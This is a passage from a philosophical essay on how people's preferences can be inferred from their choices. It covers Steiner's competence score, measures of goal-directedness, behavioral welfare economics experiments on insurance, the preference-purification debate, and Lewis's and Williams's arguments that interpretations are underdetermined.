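Charlie Steiner uses a score of this kind to define a competent preference. Mara competently prefers fruit if treating her as an agent who prefers fruit predicts her well, across many contexts, for the complexity it adds. Steiner suggests a measure for a whole model of a person:

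competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

The interpreter measures usefulness over a chosen period. If we measure it against the 100 bits needed for pure guesswork, the savings in the table are competence scores for five very small models. Over a longer period of 1,000 lunches in the same proportions, the reading with a preference and a pull would save about 383 bits, and a quirk too slight to be worth including for 100 lunches could save more bits than it takes to describe.

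Predicting Mara's lunches at one counter is a narrow test, and Steiner gives particular weight to the contexts that a person might expect to meet in real life. Mara's preference for fruit would be less competent if her answer changed whenever someone rephrased the question or made the case for cake first, or if the preference did not help explain her other preferences. Saying that she prefers fruit would not make up for these failures. A preference can be competent even if it is never satisfied. If the canteen never served fruit, Mara could still competently prefer it if that preference helped explain how she reacted to years of cake.

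Steiner doesn't expect to find one model of everything a person wants. On this view, preferences resemble the ideal gas law, which describes gases well within limits but isn't fundamental physics. A desire for bacon and a desire to stay slim can both be competent even though they conflict. Steiner calls a preference one-sided when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, and uses this category to explain when Goodhart's law makes sense.

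The formula doesn't determine which models ascribe preferences. A complete model of Mara's nerves might predict her behavior very well without using preferences at all. Steiner restricts the score to "agent-shaped" models but admits to having no full definition of them. The interpreter also has to know which actions are open to a person. Some physically possible sequence of movements would lead Mara to a cure for cancer, but nobody infers from her failure to perform it that she favors cancer. Competence also measures how useful a preference is for predicting her, which may differ from how much it matters to her, since her choices about tea may be entirely predictable while those about the things she values most are harder to predict.

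### Measuring when the intentional stance pays

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers one way to decide when to describe a system in terms of goals. It compares a device description, which lists what the system does for each input, with an agent description, which gives a goal from which the same behavior follows. Bayes' rule combines the prior probability of each description with how well it predicts the behavior, and gives a probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid.

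A device description of the lunch data needs only two lines: Mara picks fruit 96% of the time when fruit comes first, and 40% of the time when cake does. No description in terms of goals can fit better, so the choice between the two kinds of description depends on the priors. Richer evidence would help decide between them. If Mara also crossed the street for fruit, asked for it at parties and bought it on the way home, the device description would keep growing while "she likes fruit" stayed the same length.

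*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) measures how much a proposed goal helps to predict a system's decisions, compared with assuming that it picks among its options at random. It assumes that the system pursues the goal with whatever degree of reliability best fits those decisions. For Mara, the goal of eating fruit improves prediction by about 0.10 bits per lunch, or 0.39 if the goal may also depend on which dish comes first. These figures are calculated as in the table, but without the penalty for fitted numbers. Steiner's formula subtracts that penalty, so it is harder to raise a competence score by making the goal more elaborate.

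All three measures score two interpretations equally on fit if they predict the same choice probabilities. With any of these measures, the choices alone therefore can't show whether Mara wants fruit and the dish's position leads her into mistakes, or whether the dish's position is part of her goal.

### Two readings that fit equally well

The last two rows of the scoring table predict exactly the same choices. On one, Mara prefers fruit and the counter distracts her. On the other, she wants fruit when fruit comes first and cake when cake comes first, more strongly in the first case, and the remaining variation is noise. If we treat each preference as steady, they disagree about half of her lunches:

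| What Mara does | Lunches | If she prefers fruit | If she wants what the position favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes fruit when fruit is first | 48 | As she prefers | As she prefers |
| Takes cake when fruit is first | 2 | Mistake | Mistake |
| Takes fruit when cake is first | 20 | As she prefers | Mistake |
| Takes cake when cake is first | 30 | Mistake | As she prefers |

Mara makes 32 mistakes on one reading and 22 on the other, and only two lunches are mistakes on both. An interpreter who thinks she prefers fruit need not call all 32 cakes mistakes. The odds of 4 to 1 may mean that her tastes vary and that she really wants cake one day in five. Without the pull from the order of the dishes, she would then take fruit at about 80 lunches instead of 68. The order therefore reduces her fruit lunches by about 12 overall, but nobody can tell which 12.

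Stability helps somewhat here. Suppose Mara orders by phone the day before, with no counter in view. If she prefers fruit and feels a pull, she should order fruit about four times in five. If she wants whatever the position favors, we can't predict her order until someone specifies what she wants when there is no position. But the time at which she orders can still affect her choice, so the test isn't fully neutral. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack.

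The principle of charity can support either reading. If it means ascribing as few mistakes as possible, the position reading is better, with 22 mistakes against 32 for the fruit reading. If it means ascribing desires that make sense, the fruit reading is better, because few people care for its own sake whether their lunch was to the left or right of another dish. Lewis's principles of humanity favor the second kind of charity, as does his remark that in folk psychology we credit people with only a modicum of rationality. Datteri (2026) reports a related criticism of Dennett, that the intentional stance assumes too much rationality. People often fail simple reasoning puzzles such as the Wason selection task, which asks them to pick the cards that would test a rule, and an interpreter who treats every wrong card as evidence of an unusual desire has misunderstood them.

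Mara's own statement also favors fruit, but how much depends on the weight we give to speech. Suppose we treat it as one more observation, and that people who prefer fruit say so nine times in ten, while people who want whatever the position favors say "fruit" half the time. Her remark then favors the preference for fruit by log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. That is much less than the 30 bits that separate good and bad readings of the lunches, but it is enough to break a tie. Someone who thinks people have special authority about their own wants will give the remark far more weight, and will need to explain what happens when people's remarks and choices conflict on a large scale.

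These standards have no common unit. The penalty of 3.3 bits for each fitted number comes from a statistical convention, but no similar convention sets how many bits of better fit would justify ascribing a strange desire. Mara's case is easy because the two readings fit equally well and are equally complex, while charity (as Lewis understands it) and her speech both favor the reading that she wants fruit. It would be harder if the reading that she wants whatever the position favors predicted her behavior slightly better.

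### Risk preferences and insurance

Economists have already used an interpretation of some of a person's choices to judge that others are mistakes. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, Harrison and Ross (2023) reject the idea that every choice expresses what the person wants, and propose a quantitative version of Dennett's stance for judging which choices leave people better or worse off. Harrison and Ross (2023) set out the procedure in *Models of Risk Preferences*. An observer uses the best available models and evidence to estimate a person's attitude to risk and beliefs about the odds, then works out what these should lead the person to choose. A choice that matches counts as a gain in welfare, and one that doesn't counts as a loss. Harrison and Ross come very close to interpretationism when they add that, once an observer has done this rigorously,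 nobody could know anything more that is relevant to the choice, leaving aside its side effects on the wider economy.

Harrison and Ng (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*. Researchers who study insurance in developing countries often measure a policy's success by how many people buy it. Harrison and Ng object that, by this measure, nobody can lose by buying insurance. Their 111 subjects each made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries and 24 choices about whether to insure against a loss with a known probability. The policy always covered the full loss, so a buyer faced no risk. Harrison and Ng used the lottery choices to estimate each subject's attitude to risk. They then calculated the certainty equivalent of each insurance option, which is the sure amount of money that the subject would value equally. The surplus from buying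 is the certainty equivalent with insurance minus the one without it. By this measure, subjects lost expected surplus both by buying insurance when they should have declined it and by declining it when they should have bought it, and the rate of purchase was a "qualitatively incorrect guide" to welfare.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (*Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance*, 2025) applied the method to a more confusing product. Index insurance pays out according to a measurement such as rainfall rather than the buyer's own loss, so a farmer may lose a crop and receive nothing, or receive a payment without having lost anything. In the experiment, 202 students at Georgia State University each made 100 choices between lotteries and 54 decisions about insurance. They started each decision with $60, and the experimenters paid them for one decision picked at random.

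The economists list every decision one student made. They model the student's utility from x dollars as u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), and estimate from the lottery choices that r is 0.46, which means mild risk aversion. In three of the decisions, the student faced a 20% chance of losing $35, and the index was certain to match the actual loss. Going without insurance then has an expected utility of 0.2 × u(25) + 0.8 × u(60), the same as having $51.88 for sure.

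| Premium | Sure amount if insured | Surplus from buying | What the student did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $55 | +$3.12 | Bought |
| $7 | $53 | +$1.12 | Declined |
| $9 | $51 | −$0.88 | Bought |

According to the estimated preferences, the student made a mistake both by declining at $7 and by buying at $9. Even without the estimate, we can tell that something went wrong, because a student who refuses full cover for $7 has no reason to accept the same cover for $9, whatever they think of the risk, unless their attitude to it changed between the two screens.

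The $9 purchase, taken alone, is less clearly a mistake. The calculation above uses expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. Rank-dependent utility theory allows people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes or to the best ones. If the student gave the 20% chance of a loss a weight of 30%, with the same r, going without insurance would be worth only about $48, and buying at $9 would be correct.

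### What the insurance experiments found

The students bought insurance in 59% of the 10,908 decisions. By their own estimated preferences, they should have bought it in 50%.

Harrison and colleagues suspected that some students had trouble combining the probability of suffering a loss with the probability of the index matching it. To identify them, the researchers showed every student ten gambles in two forms, once in two stages and once with the probabilities already multiplied out. A consistent chooser makes the same decision both times. About 22% of the students were inconsistent on more than half of the pairs. At the insurance stage, 118 students saw a display that multiplied out the odds for them, and the other 84 did not.

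The economists also calculated each student's efficiency, which is the surplus from the student's decisions as a share of the surplus from perfect decisions, rescaled to run from 0% to 100%. A student who tossed a coin for every decision would average 50%.

| | Bought, without the display | Bought, with the display | Efficiency, without | Efficiency, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students inconsistent about two-stage gambles | 70% | 59% | 39% | 46% |
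| Other students | 57% | 59% | 50% | 47% |

The effect of the display is good evidence that the inconsistent students were making mistakes. The display removed the difference between these students and the others without changing the contracts. A taste for index insurance that disappears when someone does the multiplication is unlikely to be a preference, because it isn't stable. The result also holds without the assumption that people multiply probabilities, which could be an unfair standard to judge them by. In a model that drops this assumption, the inconsistent students in the group without the display still had an efficiency 14 percentage points below that of the others. The result is more sensitive to the definition of "inconsistent". With the standard rank-dependent model, the difference in efficiency is statistically significant if the cutoff is five or six failures out of ten, but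 not if it is two, three, four or seven.

The efficiency figures raise a larger difficulty, because no group did better on average than a coin flip would have. The student whose results are printed got 24 of the 54 decisions right and had an efficiency of 50.3%. An interpretation that predicts someone's insurance decisions no better than a coin flip hasn't shown much predictive usefulness in that part of their life, so an interpretationist should ask whether the students were very bad at buying insurance or the estimates were wrong.

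One odd result shows how much room there is to rationalize choices. Students were slightly less likely to buy when the index matched their losses more reliably, with purchases about 4.6 percentage points lower when it always matched than when it never did. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person should be more willing to buy the better-matched policy. Harrison and colleagues argue that a better match can make the policy less attractive to people who weight probabilities in certain ways. Some students may have weighted probabilities that way, and others may not have understood the product, but we can't distinguish these explanations from the purchase rate.

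Whether a choice counts as a mistake also depends on the statistical method used to estimate preferences. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalyzed the choices of the 111 subjects in the earlier experiment. The original method looks for the parameter values that make a subject's choices most probable. It produced no estimates at all for nine subjects, and none for another 22 under the most general model of risk preferences. Gao and colleagues used a Bayesian method that starts from the pattern in the whole group and adjusts it to each subject's own choices, which gave estimates for everyone. Where earlier estimates existed, most of the new ones were close to them. But the estimated utility function switched from favoring risk to disfavoring it for six subjects, and the other way for three. For a substantial number of subjects, the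 estimated efficiency of their insurance decisions was strikingly different, although the decisions were the same.

The Bayesian method resembles Lewis's practice of interpreting Karl as a member of a kind, since it uses what other people do to make sense of one person's puzzling choices. It also needs fewer choices from each person. When Gao and colleagues used a random 20 of each subject's 80 lottery choices, the efficiency scores correlated at 0.79 with those from the full set, and with 40 choices the correlation was 0.90. However, the method may make unusual people look more typical than they are.

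Even the stability of preferences over time depends on the model used to describe them. Harrison and Ross describe work by Lau, Yoo and Zhao on people who made risky choices more than once. The same choices implied stable preferences under expected utility theory but unstable ones under cumulative prospect theory, on which people judge gains and losses from a reference point. An interpreter who values stability will count this in favor of expected utility theory, but has to weigh it against the better fit a more flexible theory may give.

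### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think that the usual way of separating preferences from mistakes rests on a false picture of the mind. Their targets include the economist Richard Thaler, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who want to respect people's own preferences while correcting for their errors. These writers work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control, and treat that as what the person really prefers. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it assumes each human being has a perfectly rational agent inside, with consistent preferences, surrounded by a layer of faulty psychology that stops the agent from acting on them.

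In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who first received the mug as a gift wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Another example, adapted from Sunstein and Thaler, is nearly identical to Mara's canteen. Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Infante and colleagues ask whether a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited intelligence, information and self-control, would ignore the display. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, so he could work out which was better overall if those facts settled it. But no theory of rational choice shows that they must. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn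 to the more prominent dish, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Even if rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking here, and there is no reason to call it Joe's real preference.

If this is right, being swayed by the display isn't necessarily an error, and an economist who removes its effect may not find a hidden preference. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less and to call the more expensive choice an error. Much the same reasoning applies to the student who refused cover at $7 and bought it at $9. Infante and colleagues also don't object to economists adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as the economists don't claim to have discovered hidden preferences or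 to be correcting errors.

Hausman replied to the charge, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *‘On the Econ within’* that his reply implicitly relied on the same inner agent. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, restates the problem as a dilemma. If the purified preferences are real mental states, then people act against their own better judgment whenever they choose inconsistently, which is implausible for many of the inconsistencies that psychologists have found. If they are only the preferences that people would have in ideal conditions, it is unclear why they should count as the person's own view of what is good for them. For example, Thoma might no longer want to read if she knew everything that anyone has published, but we can't infer from this what she wants now.

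### Preferences as patterns in choice

Harrison and Ross label some choices as mistakes, so the objection seems to apply to them too. But they avoid one practice that Infante and colleagues criticize, treating all probability weighting as a reasoning error and removing it. If a student in the index insurance experiment gives extra weight to bad outcomes, Harrison and Ross count that weighting as part of the student's preferences.

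Ross (2025) suggests a more general answer in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, arguing that Dennett's intentional stance provides the best defense of the core methods of mainstream microeconomics. Critics often complain that the agents in economic models are nothing like people. Ross (2012) describes the agent as "not human, but important" in the subtitle of *The Economic Agent*. If a preference is a pattern in what someone does, as Dennett holds, then an economist can call the student's purchase at $9 a mistake by comparing it with a pattern in the student's other choices, without having to find an inner reasoner who knew better. This also offers a way to avoid both sides of Thoma's dilemma, because the pattern exists in the student's actual behavior and doesn't have to be a separate mental state.

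The answer removes the inner agent, but it doesn't explain why the pattern in the lottery choices should overrule the insurance choices. An economist could just as well estimate risk preferences from the insurance choices and call the lottery choices mistakes. For an interpretationist, the students' preferences are those on the best interpretation of all the evidence, so neither set of choices takes priority just because the experimenters collected it first. One candidate interpretation is that students have the risk preferences estimated from the lotteries but are also drawn to buying anything called insurance. Another is that they care about insurance in a way that they don't care about lotteries. These correspond to the two readings of Mara that fit her lunches equally well.

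An economist can get further with evidence like the display that multiplied out the odds, which gives a reason, independent of the lottery estimates, to think that some purchases came from a failure to follow the product. Without such evidence, it may be better to leave the question open. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose to discard only choices that we can clearly identify as mistakes, such as a vegetarian's refusal of a mince pie that she wrongly believes contains meat. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Thoma defends this approach against Sugden's criticism. In Mara's case, the approach leaves fruit and cake unranked, since she sometimes takes each. To rank fruit higher, an interpreter would first have to show that the order of the dishes distracts her, which would take more evidence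 than the 100 lunches.

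## Do a person's choices fix a single interpretation?

One hundred lunches are a small sample, and Mara may have chosen some of them by mistake. But even if she never made mistakes, and an interpreter knew what she would choose in any situation, the theorems of decision theory would not guarantee that only one interpretation fits her. Several of them seem to, and they are correct, but they don't prove this.

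### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences between pairs of options obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities on which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A typical axiom is that someone who prefers fruit to cake and cake to soup also prefers fruit to soup. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes a normative use of these theorems, to study how people ought to choose, from an interpretive use, to infer what people believe and want from their choices.

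Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelet, for example, gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

Choices between acts can reveal beliefs. Suppose Mara prefers fruit to cake, and someone offers her a choice of two vouchers. One gives her fruit if it rains tomorrow and cake if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If she takes the first, she must think rain more likely than not, because the vouchers differ only in which prize goes with which weather. Comparing rain with coin tosses can narrow down the probability she gives it. If, with fruit as the prize, she would rather bet on rain than on heads in one toss, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, she puts the chance of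 rain between 50% and 75%. Her choices between gambles then reveal her utilities. If she is indifferent between soup for certain and an even chance of fruit or cake, her utility for soup is halfway between her utilities for fruit and cake.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. The preferences also determine the utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. For example, utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for fruit, soup and cake rank all gambles over these foods the same way as utilities of 50, 40 and 30.

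The vouchers reveal how likely Mara thinks rain is only if fruit is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that the standard theorems use utilities that don't depend on the state of the world, and so are unlikely to describe real people correctly. If Mara gives rain a 60% chance, and fruit is worth 1 to her and cake 0 in any weather, the vouchers are worth 0.6 and 0.4. They are also worth 0.6 and 0.4 if she gives rain a 50% chance, fruit is worth 1.2 on a wet day and 0.8 on a dry one, and cake is still worth 0.

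Jeffrey's theory, which both Davidson and Lewis used, drops Savage's division between states, acts and outcomes. The matching theorem, by Ethan Bolker, leaves more open. If we set the utility of a certain truth at 0, and the probabilities P and utilities U fit someone's preferences, then so do these:

P\*(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × U(X))

U\*(X) = U(X) / (1 + c × U(X))

Here c is any number that keeps 1 + c × U(X) above zero for every proposition X the person considers. The product of each proposition's probability and utility stays the same, and so does the person's preference order.

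Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate the result with a woman called Karla, who considers two pieces of news. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with snow in Copenhagen. With invented numbers, and supposing for simplicity that it can't snow in both cities, two interpretations of her might be:

| | Copenhagen likelier: probability | Utility | London likelier: probability | Utility |
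|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and success | 20% | 42 | 40% | 21 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and success | 30% | 7 | 35% | 6 |
| Anything else | 50% | −21 | 25% | −42 |

Both interpretations rank these possibilities, and every combination of them, in the same order, so we can't tell from Karla's preferences which city she thinks is more likely to have snow. Davidson's interpreter has the same problem. The interpreter worked out a probability of 1/4 for a sentence from desirabilities of 3 for the sentence and −1 for its negation, but a probability of 1/2, with desirabilities of 1.5 and −1.5, may fit the same preferences.

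Hattiangadi and Stefánsson apply the point to almost any pair of unrelated propositions, which goes too far. If two propositions have the same utility, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, so the more likely one stays more likely. If Karla cared only about her career, and snow told her nothing about it, her preferences would show which city she thought more likely to have snow. The example works only if snow in one city would be better news than snow in the other. The problem would also disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla, because then only c = 0 would be allowed. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like this, and unlimited utilities lead to well-known paradoxes about gambles with infinite expected value.

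### The trilemma

The argument from these theorems to a single interpretation has two steps. First, if Mara's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can use a theorem to derive her probabilities and utilities from them. Second, if having beliefs and desires is just a matter of fitting a description in those terms, an interpreter who knows her preferences can't be wrong about what she believes and wants.

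Meacham and Weisberg object to the second step because a description can fit behavior without being true. We could describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller, for example. The same preferences also fit any number of descriptions that don't use expected utility. An interpreter could square all of Mara's probabilities and credit her with a rule that takes the square root before multiplying. Interpretationists can reply that the best description of a person is true of her, and that the squared version isn't the best because it is needlessly complicated.

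Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concentrate on the first step. They argue that an interpreter who relies on any existing theorem faces at least one of three problems:

- Underdetermination: several conflicting interpretations fit the person's preferences.
- Inapplicability: the axioms are so demanding that nobody comes close to satisfying them.
- Inaccessibility: the interpreter needs to know attitudes that the physical facts alone can't reveal.

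Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation underdetermined, as the snow example shows. Savage's theorem avoids that problem but can't be applied, because it requires preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states. These include constant acts, which have the same outcome whatever happens. Gaifman and Liu have since shown that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. Someone who believes that a meteorite might wipe out humanity would need a preference about an impossible act, one whose outcome is the same if the meteorite strikes as if humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

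Two proposals for strengthening Jeffrey's theory rely on attitudes that a person's choices don't reveal. James Joyce adds a ranking of which things the person thinks are more likely. This settles the probabilities, but the ranking is part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of meals will show which conditional she would rather have true.

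The trilemma is a strong objection to interpretationism based on representation theorems, but a weaker one to Lewis's version, which on Elliott's reading never relied on them. Jeffrey's theorem requires preferences among more propositions than any language has sentences to express. Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't require this, and Lewis only needed people to fit something like that theory. Both sides agree that a person's choices alone don't fix a single interpretation.

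### Lewis's twist

Lewis had his own argument for that conclusion, which he sketched in 1983. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through it with numbers for three possible worlds. To give them some content, suppose that in all three Mara has exactly the same experiences and makes exactly the same movements throughout her life. They differ only in what becomes of the farmer who grows her fruit. A sensible interpretation of her and a twisted one might be:

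| | Sensible: probability | Value | Twisted: probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer goes bankrupt | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Farmer breaks even | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Farmer gets rich | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| The three worlds together | 0.6 | 7 | 0.6 | 7 |

Other worlds have the remaining 0.4 of the probability, and the two interpretations agree about those. By Jeffrey's averaging formula, the group has the same value on both:

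Sensible: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7

Twisted: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7

The sensible interpretation is that Mara hopes the farmer gets rich and thinks this is the most likely of the three results. The twisted one is that she is certain he won't get rich and would rather he didn't.

The two interpretations predict the same behavior whatever Mara learns. Her movements are the same in all three worlds, so each of her options includes all three or none of them. Her experiences are also the same, so new evidence either rules out the whole group or leaves every member in place. If it raises the group's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, each world's probability goes up by half, and both averages are still 7. An interpreter can twist any other group of worlds in the same way.

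The argument assumes that Mara's basic values never change, which Lewis considered a serious oversimplification. Elliott describes how changing values might distinguish two interpretations. Suppose that people who are confident of being in a loving relationship come to care more and more about their partner. An interpretation on which someone lacks that confidence would then predict different behavior later. But Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem.

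### Life in a bubble

In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) develops Lewis's argument into what he calls the bubble puzzle. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious interpretation is that he wants to be rich in a world much like ours. On a bubble interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only inside a bubble extending a few hundred miles around him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He thinks normal worlds are almost impossible and doesn't care what happens in them. This interpretation explains his action equally well. In an extreme version, Karl believes nothing exists outside his bubble, so all his hopes concern his own surroundings.

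Williams proves that such an interpretation is always available if we assume Jeffrey's decision theory. Within any group of worlds that Karl's evidence and actions don't distinguish, an interpreter can redistribute probability and value freely, as long as the group's total probability and average value stay the same. The interpreter could give all of the group's probability to a bubble world. Karl could also have no attitude to the differences within a group. The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl literally sees the stars, the bubble extends to them, but if his evidence consists only of sensations, it shrinks to Karl himself.

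Lewis's sketch doesn't work with causal decision theory, which he preferred. In that theory, we work out what an action would achieve under each hypothesis about the causal background, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Exchanging individual bubble worlds with normal worlds changes these probabilities. In Williams's example, an action is worth 10 in a normal world and −100 in a bubble surrounded by hellfire. If the normal background has a probability of 98%, the action is worth 7.8. After Lewis's exchange, the two backgrounds are equally likely and the action is worth −45. Williams avoids this by exchanging whole backgrounds, so that the bubble takes over the normal world's probability along with the probabilities and values of everything in it. Every action then keeps its expected utility, so the puzzle returns.

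Mara still prefers taking fruit under every twisted version of an interpretation. Taking fruit is something she does, so each version gives it the same value as the original does. The interpretations differ on matters beyond her experience and control, such as what happens to her children after she dies, and people often care more about such matters than about what they eat for lunch.

### Different options and different evidence

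Savage proved that a person's choices can determine her beliefs and desires, and Lewis argued that they can't. One way to reconcile the two conclusions is to say that nobody satisfies Savage's axioms, but Elliott thinks this misses the main reason they differ. Someone who cared about only two or three things might satisfy the axioms, and Lewis's argument would still apply to her.

According to Elliott, the main reason is that Savage and Lewis start from different facts about choice. To apply Savage's theorem, an interpreter needs to know what Mara would choose if she had only certain options, whereas Lewis's interpreter knows how she would behave if she received certain evidence.

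Suppose a canteen offers fruit, cake, soup and bread, and Mara prefers them in that order. When she takes the fruit, we learn nothing about how she ranks the other three. To find out, we would need to know what she would do if she learned that she wasn't going to take fruit, and learned nothing else. But she learns things through her senses. She might see an empty fruit bowl, which also suggests that the canteen has been busy and that the soup may be running low. What she takes next shows only what she prefers after seeing the empty bowl. No sequence of sights and sounds would teach her just that she will take cake, soup or bread, and the more options she has, the more of this impossible evidence we would need.

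Even if Mara had unlimited power, her choices wouldn't reveal all her preferences. If she could bring about anything, she would always bring about the best world her evidence allowed. Her choices might then show how she ranks complete worlds, but not how she ranks propositions like "it will rain", which are true in some good worlds and some bad ones. Elliott therefore thinks the evidence leaves even more open than Lewis claimed, including many of Mara's preferences among her own possible actions.

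An interpreter could also consider what Mara would choose from other sets of options. Revealed preference theorists do this when they say that she prefers cake to soup if she would choose cake when these were her only options. Elliott argues that this principle is false in general. At any moment Mara could do a great many things, so suppose there are 100 and she prefers the 83rd to the 84th. To apply the principle, we have to imagine that she could do only these two things. If her beliefs were unchanged, nothing would explain why she had stopped doing her favorite of the 100. If she had learned that she had only these two options, something extraordinary must have happened, and she would have to rethink much of what she believes about the world. Her choice would then show what she prefers with those new beliefs, which may not be what she prefers now.

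The argument gives reason to doubt that choices could ever supply the full set of preferences that a theorem like Savage's requires. It doesn't give reason to distrust ordinary experiments, like those in which students chose between two lotteries, because Elliott accepts that the principle is plausible for small changes, such as removing a dish from a counter. But those experiments also depend on the students understanding the instructions, which a radical interpreter can't assume.

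### Harmless and harmful differences

When several interpretations fit, they may still say the same thing about the person in different numbers. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits a change in the unit or zero point of Mara's utilities. The other alternatives go further:

| Change to the interpretation | Which things she thinks likelier | Which outcomes she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| New unit or zero point for utility | Same | Same |
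| Jeffrey's alternative probabilities and utilities | Can differ | Same order, different strengths |
| Lewis's twist | Can differ | Can differ |

The two interpretations of Karla agree about the order of her preferences, but they can recommend different choices to somebody who acts for her using better information about the odds. Her preferences therefore don't settle which choice is right. Suppose an adviser can arrange either snow in Copenhagen with success for certain, or an even chance of snow in London with success or "anything else". If Karla thinks Copenhagen is more likely to have snow, her utilities make the gamble worth 10.5 and the certain result worth 7, so the adviser should gamble. If she thinks London is more likely, the gamble is worth −10.5 and the certain result 6, so the adviser should choose the certain result.

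Lewis's twist is harmful even without an adviser, because it reverses some of the person's preferences. Anyone trying to treat the farmer as Mara would want has to decide whether she hopes he gets rich.

### Ruling out the rivals

Lewis's principles of humanity count strongly against bubble interpretations, since hardly anyone would begin life expecting the universe to stop a few hundred miles away. They are less useful when all the rival interpretations are ordinary. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the rival sets of probabilities for Karla needn't differ in how natural they are, and it wouldn't be strange to expect snow in either city.

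The same difficulty arises with the farmer. Elliott gives another interpretation of the three worlds, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. The weighted average is again 7. Mara now thinks the farmer will probably go bankrupt and hopes he does, which is the sensible interpretation with bankruptcy and wealth swapped. Wanting a farmer to fail is unkind but intelligible, and if he once cheated her, this might be the more reasonable interpretation. Lewis's principles take into account what it would be reasonable to want after living Mara's life, so her history can help decide between interpretations, but Lewis never showed that it would always be enough.

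We could also look for richer evidence about how her beliefs and desires work separately. If they are distinct states, we can ask what would happen if her values changed and her beliefs didn't. Combining the sensible probabilities with the twisted values gives the group an average of 6, and combining the twisted probabilities with the sensible values gives 4.5. These differences might show up in what she would do. But this test can't distinguish the sensible interpretation from the one that swaps bankruptcy and wealth, because swapping them throughout leaves the whole pattern of results unchanged.

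Asking Mara helps to choose between interpretations only if speech counts as a separate standard. If she says "I hope he does well", that remark has the same value under the rival interpretations as under the sensible one. But under the rivals, she must be either insincere or using her words with an unusual meaning.

Some philosophers would strengthen the principle of charity instead. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which they are best disposed to know things. This would favor interpretations on which Mara's beliefs about the universe are true over those on which she lives in a bubble. But a rule that settled only her beliefs would leave her desires open. Suppose we keep the sensible probabilities and give the farmer's bankruptcy, breaking even and wealth values of 9, 9 and 5. The average is still 7, and Mara again prefers bankruptcy to wealth.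 The principle of charity therefore has to cover values as well, and interpreters may disagree about those. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret Karla in three different ways.

The last option is to accept some indeterminacy. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject this for Karla, because they assume that she really does think snow is more likely in one of the cities. An interpretationist can question that assumption, particularly if she has never thought about it. Indeterminacy between normal and bubble interpretations is much harder to accept, since there would then be no fact about whether anyone ever thinks about the stars. Williams finds this incredible. He notes that a follower of George Berkeley, the 18th-century idealist, could avoid the problem by denying that there is anything beyond experience to think about,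 but few philosophers now want to take that view.

How much indeterminacy we can accept depends on the case. If Mara has never thought about the farmer, it isn't strange to say that there is no fact about whether she wants him to get rich. It would be strange to say this if he were her brother and she lent him money and worried about his harvest. A twisted interpretation could fit that behavior too, but only if we assume she has beliefs about loans and harvests, or wishes for her brother, that hardly anyone has.

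## Can simplicity separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

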